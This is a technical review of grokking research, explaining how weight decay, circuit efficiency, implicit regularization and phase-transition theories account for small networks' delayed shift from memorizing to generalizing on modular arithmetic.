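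Their simpler network, with 128 neurons and no attention, is stronger evidence that grokking can happen without a visible cleanup. They trained it with squared error, a loss that is lowest when the output is exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. It grokked, but its outputs depended on about 122 of 128 directions both before the jump in test accuracy and well after it. Its effective rank fell by only 10 percent, nearly all of it after the jump. The narrowing that accompanies cleanup in the transformer is therefore not necessary for grokking.

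### Other accounts of the last phase

In February 2026, He and colleagues proposed one memorization stage followed by two generalization stages. Their network for modulus 23 first learned pairs whose mirror image was also in the training set. Meanwhile, its accuracy on training pairs without a mirror image fell to zero, and it memorized those afterward. Memorization is a single phase in both accounts, but this result shows that the network memorizes some pairs before others.

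During memorization, several frequencies grew inside each neuron at different speeds. In the first generalization stage, the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss dropped sharply. The second stage began around step 10,000. Weight decay became the main influence, and test accuracy rose slowly toward 100 percent.

In the run of He and colleagues, the parameter norm was still growing during the first generalization stage, whereas in the run of Nanda and colleagues, the weights were already shrinking before the test loss fell. A network can therefore get better at unseen pairs without a falling total norm, as long as the unwanted parts of the weights shrink relative to the useful ones. The training settings may explain the difference between the runs. With the learning rate and weight decay that He and colleagues report, decay removes about 0.02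 percent of each weight per step, compared with 0.1 percent in the run of Nanda and colleagues.

He and colleagues used the inverse participation ratio (IPR) to follow how each neuron settled on one frequency. Mehendale and Chopra found that a similar score rises before grokking but also rises in networks that never grok, so a rising IPR on its own is weak evidence of a generalization stage. The case for two stages depends more on the test loss and the norm. He and colleagues didn't use excluded loss to track when the generalizing circuit took over the training pairs from the memorizing circuit.

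Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, studied the phases by tracing the network's outputs back to individual training steps. Each step changes the weights by an amount that comes partly from the training examples and partly from weight decay. Eichin and colleagues proved that the effects of all these changes add up exactly to the final output for any input:

final output = starting output − Σ (sensitivity · change due to an example) − Σ (sensitivity · change due to decay)

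The first sum runs over all steps, examples and weights, and the second over all steps and weights. The change is the amount that training subtracts from a weight, and the sensitivity is how strongly the output depends on that weight during the step. Since the terms add, researchers can group them by layer, example or period of training. They have to average the sensitivity over several points within each step. With 10 points, the formula reproduced about 75 percent of the predictions of a transformer trained on addition mod 113, and with 100 points it reproduced all of them.

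The results support the earlier learning phases but describe the last one differently. After memorization, the network learns a sequence of internal representations that can carry out the task. In the final phase, the input embedding and the last layers align with that sequence. This fits Nanda and colleagues' measurements, which show the Gini coefficient rising sharply during cleanup in both the embedding and the weights from the neurons to the logits. On this account, the last phase rebuilds the input embedding and last layers as well as shrinking what memorization left behind. The formula shows how much each change contributed to the output, but it can't show whether test accuracy would still have jumped if the outer layers had not aligned.

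## Why weight decay removes the memorizing circuit

Both circuits give the right answers on the training pairs, so those answers alone can't explain why the network shifts from one to the other. In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed that one circuit needs less weight than the other to produce the same answers, and that weight decay therefore favors it.

Cross-entropy loss pushes the correct logit up with a force equal to one minus the probability of the correct answer. With modulus 11 and all other logits at 0, that force is 0.063 when the correct logit is 5 and only 0.00045 when it is 10. Weight decay pulls the weights toward zero with a force that depends on their size, not on the network's performance. If the logits of the two circuits add, a growing generalizing circuit weakens the force that holds up the memorizing circuit. Weight decay then shrinks the memorizing weights, even though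 the loss never pushes the correct logit down.

A strong memorizing circuit also weakens the gradient that would build up the rule, so this mutual weakening alone doesn't explain why the rule replaces memorization. Varma and colleagues attribute the replacement to a difference in efficiency between the two circuits.

### Efficiency and the critical dataset size

A circuit is more efficient if it needs less parameter norm to produce logits of a given size. Suppose the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm of the generalizing circuit to produce the same logits. Weight decay penalizes the square of the norm, so the memorizing circuit's penalty is four times as large. If training shifts some of the output from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing circuit without changing the logits, the cross-entropy loss on the training pairs stays the same and the total loss falls.

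Varma and colleagues explain why the generalizing circuit needs less weight norm by comparing a network trained on a set of examples with one trained on the same set plus one more. The second network needs extra norm only if the first gets the new example wrong. A generalizing circuit gets every new example right, so the norm it needs stays the same as the training set grows, while a memorizing circuit gets nearly every new example wrong and needs more norm as examples are added.

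With only a handful of examples, memorizing them probably takes smaller weights than computing the rule. At some larger dataset size, called the critical size, the two circuits are equally efficient. Weight decay favors the rule above this size and memorization below it, so Varma and colleagues predicted that a grokked network would go back to memorizing if they trained it further on too few examples (ungrokking). They thought a network trained near the critical size might settle on a mixture of both circuits (semi-grokking). If a task has very few possible inputs, even training on all of them might not make the rule more efficient than memorization.

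The strength of the weight decay shouldn't affect the critical dataset size, because the same factor α multiplies the penalty on both circuits. It should affect only how long the network takes to switch from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one.

For addition mod 113, Varma and colleagues put the typical critical size somewhat below 1,500 pairs, or 12 percent of the table. Nanda and colleagues had trained on 20 percent and seen no generalization within 40,000 epochs. These results are compatible because the time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks. Some of Varma and colleagues' runs near the critical size took millions of epochs, so a network can keep memorizing for a very long time even though the rule needs smaller weights.

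### Measuring what each circuit costs

Varma and colleagues tested the prediction about how much parameter norm each circuit needs by training networks that contained only one of the circuits. To isolate memorization, they gave all training pairs random labels, which left no rule to find, and attributed the whole parameter norm to memorizing. To isolate the rule, they trained on large parts of the addition table and kept networks in which more than 95 percent of the size of the logits came from the cosine waves of the Fourier algorithm. They varied the training set size, weight decay and random starting weights, and recorded the correct logit and parameter norm at the end of each run.

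They then sorted the runs into six groups, each with similar logits. As predicted, the norm needed for a given logit rose with the number of training examples in the random-label networks and stayed flat in the rule-only networks.

Results varied a lot between random seeds, which set the starting weights. When Varma and colleagues plotted all the rule-only runs together, larger norms didn't seem to go with larger logits. The relationship appeared only among runs with the same seed and training set size but different weight decay. They suspect that each seed leads to a different version of the circuit, for example with different key frequencies, and that some versions are more efficient. The memorizing networks varied even more, and the most efficient of them needed less norm than the generalizing networks.

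The critical dataset size is therefore a range, and Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified. One network that started from random weights reached about 70 percent test accuracy with around 2,000 training pairs, while networks that started from grokked weights had the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000.

Random labels may also exaggerate how much a circuit must store to memorize a real addition table. A circuit can store 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 as one fact by ignoring the order of the inputs, but with random labels it has to store them separately. When the training set is 30 percent of the table, ignoring order would reduce the number of facts to store by about 15 percent, which is too little to overturn the result but enough to shift the critical size.

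### Why the cheaper circuit comes second

Efficiency explains which circuit dominates in the end, but not why the network memorizes first. Varma and colleagues explain the order by adding that the generalizing circuit develops more slowly. They tested the two ideas together in their toy model by making each circuit's strength the product of two numbers. The gradient for one number depends on the size of the other, so a circuit grows slowly if one of its numbers starts out tiny.

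In the first simulation, the memorizing circuit needed twice as much norm as the generalizing one but had a starting number 200 times as large. The network grokked. The generalizing circuit had grown noticeably only by step 2,500, and then it replaced the memorizing circuit and the total norm fell. When Varma and colleagues made the generalizing circuit need more norm than the memorizing one, the test loss never fell. When they let both circuits grow equally fast, the test loss fell at the same time as the training loss.

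The simulation assumes the difference in speed. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (May 2026) measured it in transformers trained on division tables. The experimenters timed memorization on random labels and generalization on the real task, using the same number of training examples for both. Memorization was slow when the labels filled much of the network's storage capacity. According to their fitted formula, memorization takes about 37 epochs when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 when they fill half.

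Small networks could therefore generalize without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. As networks grew, memorization sped up more than generalization did, and it became the faster of the two at roughly the size where grokking began. The match was only rough, partly because a network learning the real task may also memorize along the way. But it supports the idea that grokking depends on how quickly each circuit develops as well as on how heavily weight decay penalizes it. No one has yet explained why the generalizing circuit develops more slowly than the memorizing one in large networks.

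### How much of the memorizing circuit is left

When the generalizing circuit needs less parameter norm than the memorizing circuit, weight decay could remove the memorizing circuit completely or only shrink it. Varma and colleagues show which happens in their toy model (Theorem D.4). Each circuit *i* has a strength *w*ᵢ and needs parameter norm *P*ᵢ at strength 1. The theorem assumes that all circuits produce identical logits on the training examples.

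The cost of a stronger circuit depends on how outputs grow with weights. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by *c* multiplies the output by *c*^κ, because each layer contributes one factor of *c*. A circuit at strength *w* then needs a norm of *w*^(1/κ) · *P*. The theorem covers any penalty based on the *q*-th power of the norm, and ordinary weight decay is the case *q* = 2:

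total loss = training loss + (α/*q*) · Σ ( *w*ᵢ^(1/κ) · *P*ᵢ )^*q*

The strengths that minimize this total fall into two cases:

- If κ ≥ *q*, every circuit that costs more than the cheapest one gets a strength of zero.
- If κ < *q*, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to *P*^(−*q*κ/(*q*−κ)).

The proof rests on the fact that the circuits are interchangeable on the training set. Because their logits are identical, the training loss depends only on the sum of the strengths. Moving a little strength from one circuit to another leaves that loss unchanged, so only the penalty matters. The penalty for adding a little more strength to circuit *i* is proportional to

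*P*ᵢ^*q* · *w*ᵢ^(*q*/κ − 1)

If κ is greater than *q*, the exponent of *w* is negative, so the penalty for each added unit of strength (the marginal penalty) falls as a circuit grows. The total penalty is then lowest when all the strength is in the circuit with the smallest penalty at a given strength. At κ = *q*, the marginal penalty is constant, and the same circuit again takes all the strength. If κ is less than *q*, the marginal penalty starts at zero and rises with strength. A small amount of any circuit then adds almost no penalty, so none disappears. The optimum is where the marginal penalties are equal, which gives the formula.

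For example, let the generalizing circuit have a norm cost of 1 and the memorizing circuit a cost of 2, with ordinary weight decay.

| κ | Exponent of *P* | Memorizing strength as a share of generalizing strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −3 | 1/8 |
| 1.6 | −8 | 1/256 |
| 2 or more | none | 0 |

With κ = 1.2, the extra weight decay penalty per unit of added strength is proportional to *P*² · *w*^(2/3). This is 1 · 4 = 4 for a generalizing circuit of strength 8 and 4 · 1 = 4 for a memorizing circuit of strength 1, so shifting strength between them in either direction would not lower the total penalty.

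A memorizing circuit with an eighth of the generalizing circuit's strength can't change any answers in this model, because the rule's logit is far higher on every unseen pair. But more training won't remove the memorizing circuit, so some memorization can remain even when test accuracy is near perfect. The factor α doesn't appear in the formula, so stronger decay weakens both circuits without changing the ratio between them.

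It is unclear which case applies to real networks. If κ were simply the number of layers, it would be at least 2 in any network with a hidden layer, and the memorizing circuit would vanish. But when Varma and colleagues started from grokked weights and trained networks to convergence on sets of different sizes, the ratio of the generalizing logit to the memorizing one rose smoothly over six orders of magnitude as the set grew. That looks more like a mixture of the two circuits than the complete loss of one. Their way of splitting the logits is imprecise, and real circuits share weights, so the result doesn't establish a value for κ.

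The assumption of identical training logits fails for exceptions, the training pairs whose labels break the rule. If 5 + 9 mod 11 is in the training set with the label 7, the memorizing circuit raises the logit for 7 and the generalizing circuit raises the logit for 3. With a memorizing logit of 6 and a generalizing logit of 2, the loss on this pair is about 0.04. If training shifts strength from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing circuit until the logits are 1 and 7, the loss rises to 6.0. The same shift leaves the loss unchanged on a correctly labeled training pair, where both circuits raise the same logit. So the theorem gives no reason to expect weight decay to remove the part of the memorizing circuit that stores exceptions.

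### A slow slide toward smaller weights

Theorem D.4 describes where training ends but not how it gets there, and it treats the circuits as separate objects, each with its own strength. Two mathematical papers from 2025 drop the assumption of separate circuits and follow all the weights of a network at once.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model with two weights computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and has to learn addition from a single training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. Starting from (−1, 1), the model quickly reaches (0, 2), which gives the right answer for 1 + 1 but 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights along the line of perfect solutions to the point with the smallest norm, (1, 1), where the model adds any two numbers correctly.

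*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that training has these two phases for a broad class of losses when the weight decay λ is very small. In the fast phase, the weights move almost as if there were no decay, until they reach a set of solutions that fit the training data. In the slow phase, which takes time of order 1/λ, they move through that set in whichever direction reduces the norm fastest. Musat independently reached much the same result. Near a perfect fit, the gradient of the loss points almost straight back toward the set of perfect solutions, so the loss keeps the weights within the set and only the decay moves them along it.

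In an experiment by Boursier and colleagues, a model had to fill in a 20-by-20 table of numbers from half of its entries. The full table combined only three independent patterns, but the model could use up to ten. It soon fitted the known entries using large amounts of all ten. Much later, all but three began to shrink, and the model recovered the original table. This resembles the drop in effective rank that Mehendale and Chopra measured in grokking transformers.

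Musat tested the idea on modular addition. In small networks, the weight updates followed the predicted direction most closely during grokking. Reducing the norm was also enough to produce the rule in a simulation for modulus 37, where the last layer was always the best possible one for the current embedding, so the training loss was exactly zero throughout. Test accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and reached 100 percent after about 2,000, and the embeddings of the numbers formed circles, as the Fourier algorithm requires.

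On this account, the memorizing circuit doesn't have to be removed as a unit. The two weights in Musat's example encode the memorizing solution at first and the rule later, and every pair of values they pass through in between also fits the training example.

Neither theorem covers the standard grokking experiments, though, because those use cross-entropy loss. Boursier and colleagues assume that the weights would converge without decay, but under cross-entropy they would keep growing once the network fits its training set. Musat's proof is for squared error. The theorems also don't show that the solution with the smallest norm is the one that generalizes, which the efficiency argument addresses.

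The 1/λ timescale suggests that slow decay alone doesn't explain the delay. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, weight decay shrank weights by 0.1 percent per step, so a weight that the loss did not maintain would have fallen to about 0.03 percent of its original size during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. Yet the wrong scores on unseen pairs lasted until the end of that phase. The loss probably maintained the weights behind those scores, because the same weights also produced correct answers on training pairs.

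### Weight decay also builds the rule

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) argues that weight decay, besides shrinking weights, also drives the growth of the rule by preventing the network from ever fitting its training set exactly.

Their theory, from September 2026, breaks the correct outputs into separate patterns. For modular addition these are waves of different frequencies. Each pattern has a strength Λ, which measures how easily small changes in the weights can produce it in the output. The theory applies to networks trained with squared error in which multiplying all weights by *c* multiplies the output by *c*^*D*, so *D* plays the same role as κ. After the initial fit, the fraction of each pattern that is still missing from the output is

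missing fraction = *D*λ / (Λ + *D*λ)

With *D* = 2 and λ = 0.01, only 2 percent of a pattern of strength 1 is missing, but half of a pattern of strength 0.02 is. The weak patterns are those the network's current internal features represent poorly, and after memorization they include the waves the rule needs.

As long as part of a wave is missing, the leftover error causes training to strengthen the features that can produce that wave, while weight decay shrinks them. The features grow slowly because this error is small. For small λ, the missing fraction is roughly proportional to λ, so the features take a time of order 1/λ to develop, the same timescale that Boursier and colleagues found.

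The delay, measured in training steps, should be proportional to 1 / (learning rate · weight decay). Pracher and colleagues tested this on 7,560 small networks for addition mod 23, covering 84 learning rates and 90 levels of decay. Among the networks that grokked, the time when test accuracy first rose followed this relationship. It also held in 1,890 transformers, although transformers don't meet the theory's assumptions. With too much decay, the features could no longer grow strong enough for the network to generalize, and with still more, the network couldn't fit its training set. Pearce and colleagues had seen the same sequence of outcomes in their simpler puzzle in 2023.

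The timing alone doesn't confirm the mechanism. Pracher and colleagues note that linear models, whose features can't change, can show the same kind of delay. They also assume, without deriving it, that leftover error strengthens the matching features, and they follow only one frequency at a time. More direct support comes from a network trained on addition mod 97, where wave patterns in the features kept getting sharper after training accuracy leveled off.

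### Grokking without weight decay

All of these explanations depend on weight decay, but Power and colleagues left it out of the run that made grokking famous. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their account, though they think it makes the account incomplete rather than wrong. They suggest that something else also favors efficient circuits, and that the speed of the switch away from the memorizing circuit depends on the combined effect of this influence and weight decay. This would explain why grokking slows as weight decay weakens but doesn't always disappear.

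The most likely candidate is implicit regularization, the tendency of gradient descent itself to reach certain solutions. Under cross-entropy loss, the weights of a network that has fitted its training set keep growing, but not all in the same proportion. Theoretical work on simplified networks has shown that the weights gradually shift toward solutions with a large gap between the correct logit and the others, relative to the parameter norm. This ratio is close to the definition of efficiency. The memorizing circuit could then lose influence without shrinking at all, because the circuit that implements the rule outgrows it.

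Squared error doesn't have this effect, because the network can fit its targets exactly, at which point training stops. Boursier and colleagues write that, as far as they know, grokking without weight decay occurs in classification but not in regression, where the network must match numerical targets. They also cite earlier work in which the transition came much later and was less sharp without weight decay.

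Other researchers describe grokking as a change from "lazy" to "rich" training. In the lazy stage, the network fits its examples while its internal features hardly change, and in the rich stage it learns new features. On this view, weight decay can trigger or speed up the change but isn't essential. Pracher and colleagues' theory belongs to this line of work, and in it weight decay is the trigger.

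A network that groks without weight decay can later lose its test accuracy. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on a small set of handwritten digits with no decay. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps and peaked at around a million, while the parameter norm kept increasing, so grokking doesn't always require the total norm to fall. By 10 million steps, test accuracy had dropped to about 50 percent, although training accuracy was still perfect and the training set hadn't changed. Adding weight decay made the drop smaller. Prakash and Martin point out that the efficiency account doesn't predict this collapse, since it assumes weight decay. The experiment suggests that without decay, whatever favors the rule can be too weak or too temporary to preserve it.

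### Weight that the training answers don't need

In November 2026, *Grokking Can Be Steered* tested the weight-decay explanation by changing the learning rule, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. The usual rule follows the gradient of the loss, but others depart from it, for example by sending errors backward through fixed random connections.

The null-space norm is the amount of weight in directions where small changes to the weights leave all outputs on the training set unchanged. The loss gradient has no component in these directions, so only weight decay acts there, and it should shrink the weights steadily. If a learning rule keeps pushing in such a direction for some other reason, it can keep the weights from shrinking.

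In Musat's two-weight model, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the answer to the training example, 1 + 1. The solution (0, 2) has a null-space component with a norm of 1.41, and the solution (1, 1) has none. That component doesn't affect the training answer, but it makes the answer to 3 + 5 wrong.

The comparison covered nine learning rules on addition mod 31, with three runs each and the same weight decay. Five rules led to grokking in every run, and four led only to memorization. The null-space norm started at about 30 and ended at 5.3 to 8.5 on average under the rules that grokked, and at 26 to 135 under those that didn't. The null-space norm already separated the two groups by epoch 300, when all 27 networks had perfect training accuracy and zero test accuracy, but the total parameter norm did not.

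Three of the rules form a controlled experiment, each mixing the gradient with a push at right angles to it. The networks grokked when the push took a new random direction at every step, but only memorized when its direction stayed fixed. They also grokked when the direction was fixed but the push faded as the training loss fell. A lasting push in one direction can maintain weight that decay would otherwise remove, whereas random pushes largely cancel out. This is good evidence that grokking in these networks depends on decay being able to remove weight that isn't needed to produce the training answers.

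However, the null-space norm doesn't predict grokking in general. With the usual learning rule and very weak decay, all five networks grokked even though their null-space norm at epoch 300 was 31, higher than in some of the networks that only memorized. With no decay, the norm was 36, and none of the five networks had generalized after 15,000 epochs. They might have grokked eventually, since Power and colleagues' network needed about a million steps without decay.

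## Whether the handover is gradual or abrupt

Weight decay removes only a tiny fraction of each weight per step, and the waves of the generalizing circuit grow smoothly. Yet test accuracy can stay near chance for thousands of steps and then rise sharply. This is possible because a steady change in the logits can affect accuracy very unevenly. How abrupt the handover looks therefore depends partly on whether researchers measure the weights, the logits, the loss or the accuracy.

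### A steady exchange with a sudden result

The toy model of Varma and colleagues is simple enough to show this with exact numbers. With 113 possible answers, an unseen pair has one right answer, which gets a logit of *g* from the generalizing circuit. The memorizing circuit gives one wrong answer a logit of *m*, and the other 111 answers have a logit of 0. Leaving out the weight decay penalty, the probability of the right answer and the test loss are:

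*p* = e^*g* / ( e^*g* + e^*m* + 111 )

test loss = −log *p*

On a training pair, both circuits raise the logit of the same answer, so that logit depends only on the sum *g* + *m*. Suppose the sum stays at 12 while training steadily moves strength from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. The parameter norms below use the settings from the researchers' simulation, in which the memorizing circuit needs twice as much norm as the generalizing one and κ is 1.2.

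| Generalizing strength | Memorizing strength | Parameter norm | Right answer, training pair | Right answer, unseen pair | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 13.7 | 99.93% | 0.03% | 8.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 11.8 | 99.93% | 1.7% | 4.1 |
| 6 | 6 | 10.0 | 99.93% | 44% | 0.82 |
| 8 | 4 | 8.5 | 99.93% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 2 | 7.7 | 99.93% | 99.5% | 0.005 |

From each row to the next, the same amount of strength moves from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. The norm falls a little with each row and the training loss stays at 0.0007, but the probability of the right answer on an unseen pair rises from 1.7 to 95 percent in two rows. The odds of the right answer against the memorized one are e^(*g*−*m*). Moving one unit of strength changes the difference by two, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. The climb from 5 to 95 percent therefore takes less than a third of the full exchange.

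Accuracy changes even more suddenly, because the answer flips from wrong to right when the two strengths are equal. An exception would flip at the same point, from its stored label to the rule's answer. But the test loss falls in almost a straight line from the start, because it is roughly *m* − *g* while the memorizing circuit dominates.

In real networks, the stray scores differ from pair to pair, so the answers flip at different times and test accuracy takes a while to climb. A bigger discrepancy is that test loss falls during circuit formation in the toy model, but stayed high and flat throughout that phase in the main run of Nanda and colleagues. Either the stray scores grew along with the generalizing circuit for a time, or the outputs of the two circuits don't simply add. The toy model shows that accuracy can jump without a jump inside the network, but not that real networks have no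 internal jump.

### Changes before accuracy moves

Restricted loss revealed early progress on modular addition, but it doesn't on every task. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) trained networks to decide whether two numbers have the same parity. In a typical run, the network fitted its training set by epoch 375 but reached 95 percent test accuracy only around epoch 9,600. On this task, restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss.

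Lin and Wang therefore tested how networks responded to a brief disturbance. They took a saved network from the plateau, raised or lowered the weight decay, then restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later the network generalized. They tried ten different changes in weight decay at many points along the plateau. They trained 239,260 disturbed copies of 70 networks on the even-or-odd task, the three-position parity task of Merrill and colleagues, and modular addition.

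In the typical run, disturbances before about epoch 5,000 had no orderly effect, and a larger increase in weight decay didn't reliably make the network generalize earlier. Between epochs 5,000 and 5,500, a pattern appeared in which the network generalized earlier the more Lin and Wang raised the decay, and later the more they lowered it. Test accuracy was still at chance and stayed there for thousands more epochs. The same pattern appeared on all three tasks, so these networks had changed in some important way well before their accuracy did.

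They also compared each disturbed network with the undisturbed one, taking both at the point where they first reached the same test accuracy. If two networks have found essentially the same solution, moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other shouldn't raise the test loss much. The loss often rose sharply along this line after early disturbances but hardly at all after late ones. This suggests that a small push early in the plateau could send the network toward a different solution, while a later push mostly changed how long it took to reach the same one. On modular addition, the rise in loss was already small well before the timing effects became orderly. The late stage resembles the slow drift described by Boursier and colleagues and Musat, in which weight decay sets the speed along a path that the training set largely determines.

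The parameter norm didn't reflect this change. Throughout the plateau in the even-or-odd runs, it stayed within about 4 percent of its value at the end of memorization. By contrast, Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found that the norm fell steadily in networks with two hidden layers trained on modular addition and division. This happened in all 14 tracked runs that had a real delay, and the median network generalized at 42 percent of the norm it had after memorizing. A steadily falling norm is therefore common in modular arithmetic but isn't a general sign of an approaching handover.

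The volume of a solution, which is the size of the surrounding region of weight space where the loss stays low, also changes during the plateau. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize (2025)* reports that this volume shrinks throughout training on modular arithmetic, even while test accuracy is flat. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the training loss hardly changed, but the volume shrank significantly and test accuracy rose greatly.

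### Networks that stop halfway

If the handover is gradual, some networks might stop partway through. Varma and colleagues looked for such networks near the critical dataset size, where the two circuits need about the same norm. They trained 200 transformers on addition mod 113, with ten random seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size. Since the efficiency of both circuits varies with the seed, they expected a few networks to have evenly matched circuits by chance.

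At least 6 of the 200 networks clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, meaning their test accuracy had risen long after memorization but only to a middling level. One reached 83 percent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or passed through several plateaus, before generalizing fully.

The researchers examined one run with 1,532 training pairs in detail. Its test accuracy rose to about 55 percent at epoch 8 million and stayed there for ten million epochs. Then the parameter norm suddenly dropped and test accuracy rose to 100 percent. They suspect that the network had learned a more efficient version of the generalizing circuit that takes longer to develop. They say they cherry-picked this run, and they can't explain why its test loss rose again at epoch 32 million.

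A mixture of the two circuits could plausibly explain the 55 percent test accuracy, though an incomplete version of the rule might also produce middling accuracy. Treating 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 as the same fact can't account for it, because with 12 percent of the table in the training set, this would help on only about 12 percent of the test pairs. It is also unclear whether any of these states is permanent, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully with more training.

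Test accuracy is a poor way to find mixtures. In the worked example, the probability of the right answer on an unseen pair lies between 5 and 95 percent only when the generalizing strength is between about 4.6 and 8.1. A network with a generalizing strength of 9 and a memorizing strength of 3 still contains plenty of memorization, but it gives the right answer a probability of 98 percent, so there could be many more mixtures than semi-grokked networks.

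The logits provide a more direct comparison. Varma and colleagues trained grokked networks further on 390 to 1,494 pairs. The ratio of the generalizing logit to the memorizing one rose smoothly with the number of pairs, over six orders of magnitude, even among networks with similar parameter norms. If only the more efficient circuit could survive, the ratio should have switched abruptly at some number of pairs.

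Starting from grokked networks made this a better test of where training ends. In every run, these networks converged to a lower training loss than a network trained from random weights, which had therefore stopped short of the best solution.

The known bias in splitting the logits can't explain the result. For a pure lookup table, it would make the ratio rise only about fourfold, from 0.03 at 390 pairs to 0.13 at 1,494. The extremes of the measured range are still hard to interpret, because a tiny error in a memorizing logit close to zero changes the ratio enormously. The steady change between the extremes is better evidence that mixtures exist.

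### Grokking as a phase transition

Several researchers argue that grokking is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, which is a stronger claim than that the accuracy curve is steep. In a first-order transition, such as water boiling, the density jumps from one value to another, and liquid and vapor can exist side by side. In a continuous transition, such as a heated magnet losing its magnetism, the quantity changes without a jump, but there is an exact point where its behavior changes. A crossover may be steep, but it is smooth everywhere. Transitions are perfectly sharp only in infinitely large systems, so a steep curve from a single network isn't enough to tell which of the three occurred.

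Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, developed a theory of the first-order kind. It describes networks trained with random noise until they settle, and it covers changes in the amount of data, the noise or the network's width, rather than changes over time. Each neuron has a score Φ for how closely its weights match a feature of the task. The probability of finding a neuron at a given score is proportional to

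e^(−*d* · *S*(Φ))

where *d* is a large number, such as the number of inputs, and *S* is a curve that depends on the task and the training settings. Since *d* multiplies *S*, small differences in *S* have huge effects. With *d* = 150, a score where *S* is higher by 0.05 is about 1,800 times less likely.

With little data, the lowest point of *S* is at Φ = 0, and all neurons ignore the feature. As the amount of data grows, another low point develops at a high score. Once it is as low as the first, some neurons move to it. They can't all move at once, because neurons that have learned the feature reduce the network's remaining error, so there is less benefit in others learning it too. Rubin and colleagues call these neurons droplets, by analogy with compressed water vapor, in which forming droplets lowers the pressure that causes more to form. With still more data, every neuron learns the feature.

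This theory predicts that many networks will be partway through the change but few individual neurons will be. Each neuron either has learned the feature or hasn't, but any proportion of a network's neurons can have learned it. The network can therefore change gradually even if every neuron changes abruptly.

Rubin and colleagues tested the theory on 200 two-layer networks that had to learn a cubic function of one direction in their input. The smallest version had 150 inputs, 700 neurons and 3,000 training examples. As they scaled everything up, the point where networks began to learn the cubic part became sharper, and some neurons' scores clustered around the predicted high value. For modular addition, they solved their equations numerically for modulus 401 but didn't train networks to check the result. That calculation also treats the whole addition table as training data, so it has no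 unseen pairs and no separate memorizing circuit. The calculation is therefore more useful as evidence that single neurons change abruptly than as an explanation of how a rule replaces memorization.

Other researchers doubt that a barrier separates memorization from generalization. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape (2026)* describes work by Zhang and colleagues, who compare grokking to glass slowly relaxing toward equilibrium. They found that generalizing solutions occupy much more of weight space than memorizing ones, and that the number of accessible states doesn't collapse between the two. In this view, the delay comes from slow movement through intermediate states.

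In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to test the phase-transition idea with the methods physicists use. They trained small transformers on modular addition with 13 prime moduli from 53 to 251, using ten training fractions and 50 seeds for each combination. For each trained network, they measured how much of the variation in its internal activity lay in the five strongest directions. A follow-up used moduli up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions.

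As the modulus grew, this measure changed more steeply around the same training fraction, about 40 percent of the table. The variation between seeds also kept growing with the modulus, whereas in a simple smooth crossover it should level off. Bi and colleagues conclude that a smooth crossover is unlikely, but they couldn't determine the kind of transition. One statistic at the two largest moduli suggested a first-order transition, but that should split the networks near the boundary into two groups, and they found only one.

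The boundary may partly reflect the time limit, since some of the networks that failed to generalize may just have needed longer. Bi and colleagues stopped training after at most 40,000 steps. Nanda and colleagues saw grokking with 30 percent of the table, and Varma and colleagues estimated a critical size below 12 percent.

Kataria reports a similar boundary for weight decay. Nearly all networks grokked at 1.0 or above, but fewer than 60 percent did at 0.1. The same problem arises because the runs stopped at 150,000 steps, and by Kataria's formula, cutting weight decay tenfold makes grokking take more than four times as long. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) finds a sharp transition in the training gradients across eight model sizes, but a change in the gradients doesn't show how much each circuit contributes to the output.

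### Waiting for an escape

In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (June 2026), Ersoy and Wiesner apply the idea of a first-order transition to the delay before grokking. They argue that a network can get stuck in a metastable state, which is stable against small changes even though a better state exists, just as water can stay liquid below its freezing point. In networks with three or more layers, weight decay penalizes the first bit of a new feature especially heavily. This creates a barrier to learning the feature, because it has to reach a certain strength before further growth lowers the total loss.

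Training usually estimates the gradient from small random batches of examples, which adds noise, and eventually the noise may carry the network over the barrier. The expected waiting time τ follows the same law as many chemical reactions:

log τ = constant + barrier height / *T*

where the effective temperature *T* is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The theory predicts a series of plateaus, up to one for each feature the network has to learn, with a quick jump after each. Intermediate states would be stages with some features learned and others missing, and the network would spend little time between them.

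Ersoy and Wiesner tested this on three-layer linear networks with 170 weights and two features to learn. Networks that started from random weights learned both in about ten epochs. To produce a delay, they used stronger weight decay to remove one or both features, then lowered the decay again. A network missing one feature stayed stuck for about 5,500 epochs, and one missing both took more than 10,000 epochs to recover them, in two stages. Across five learning rates with 50 seeds each, the waiting times followed the predicted law closely. But the barrier height calculated from these times was about 50 times the height of the lowest barrier in the loss. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute this difference to the many other directions in which the weights can move.

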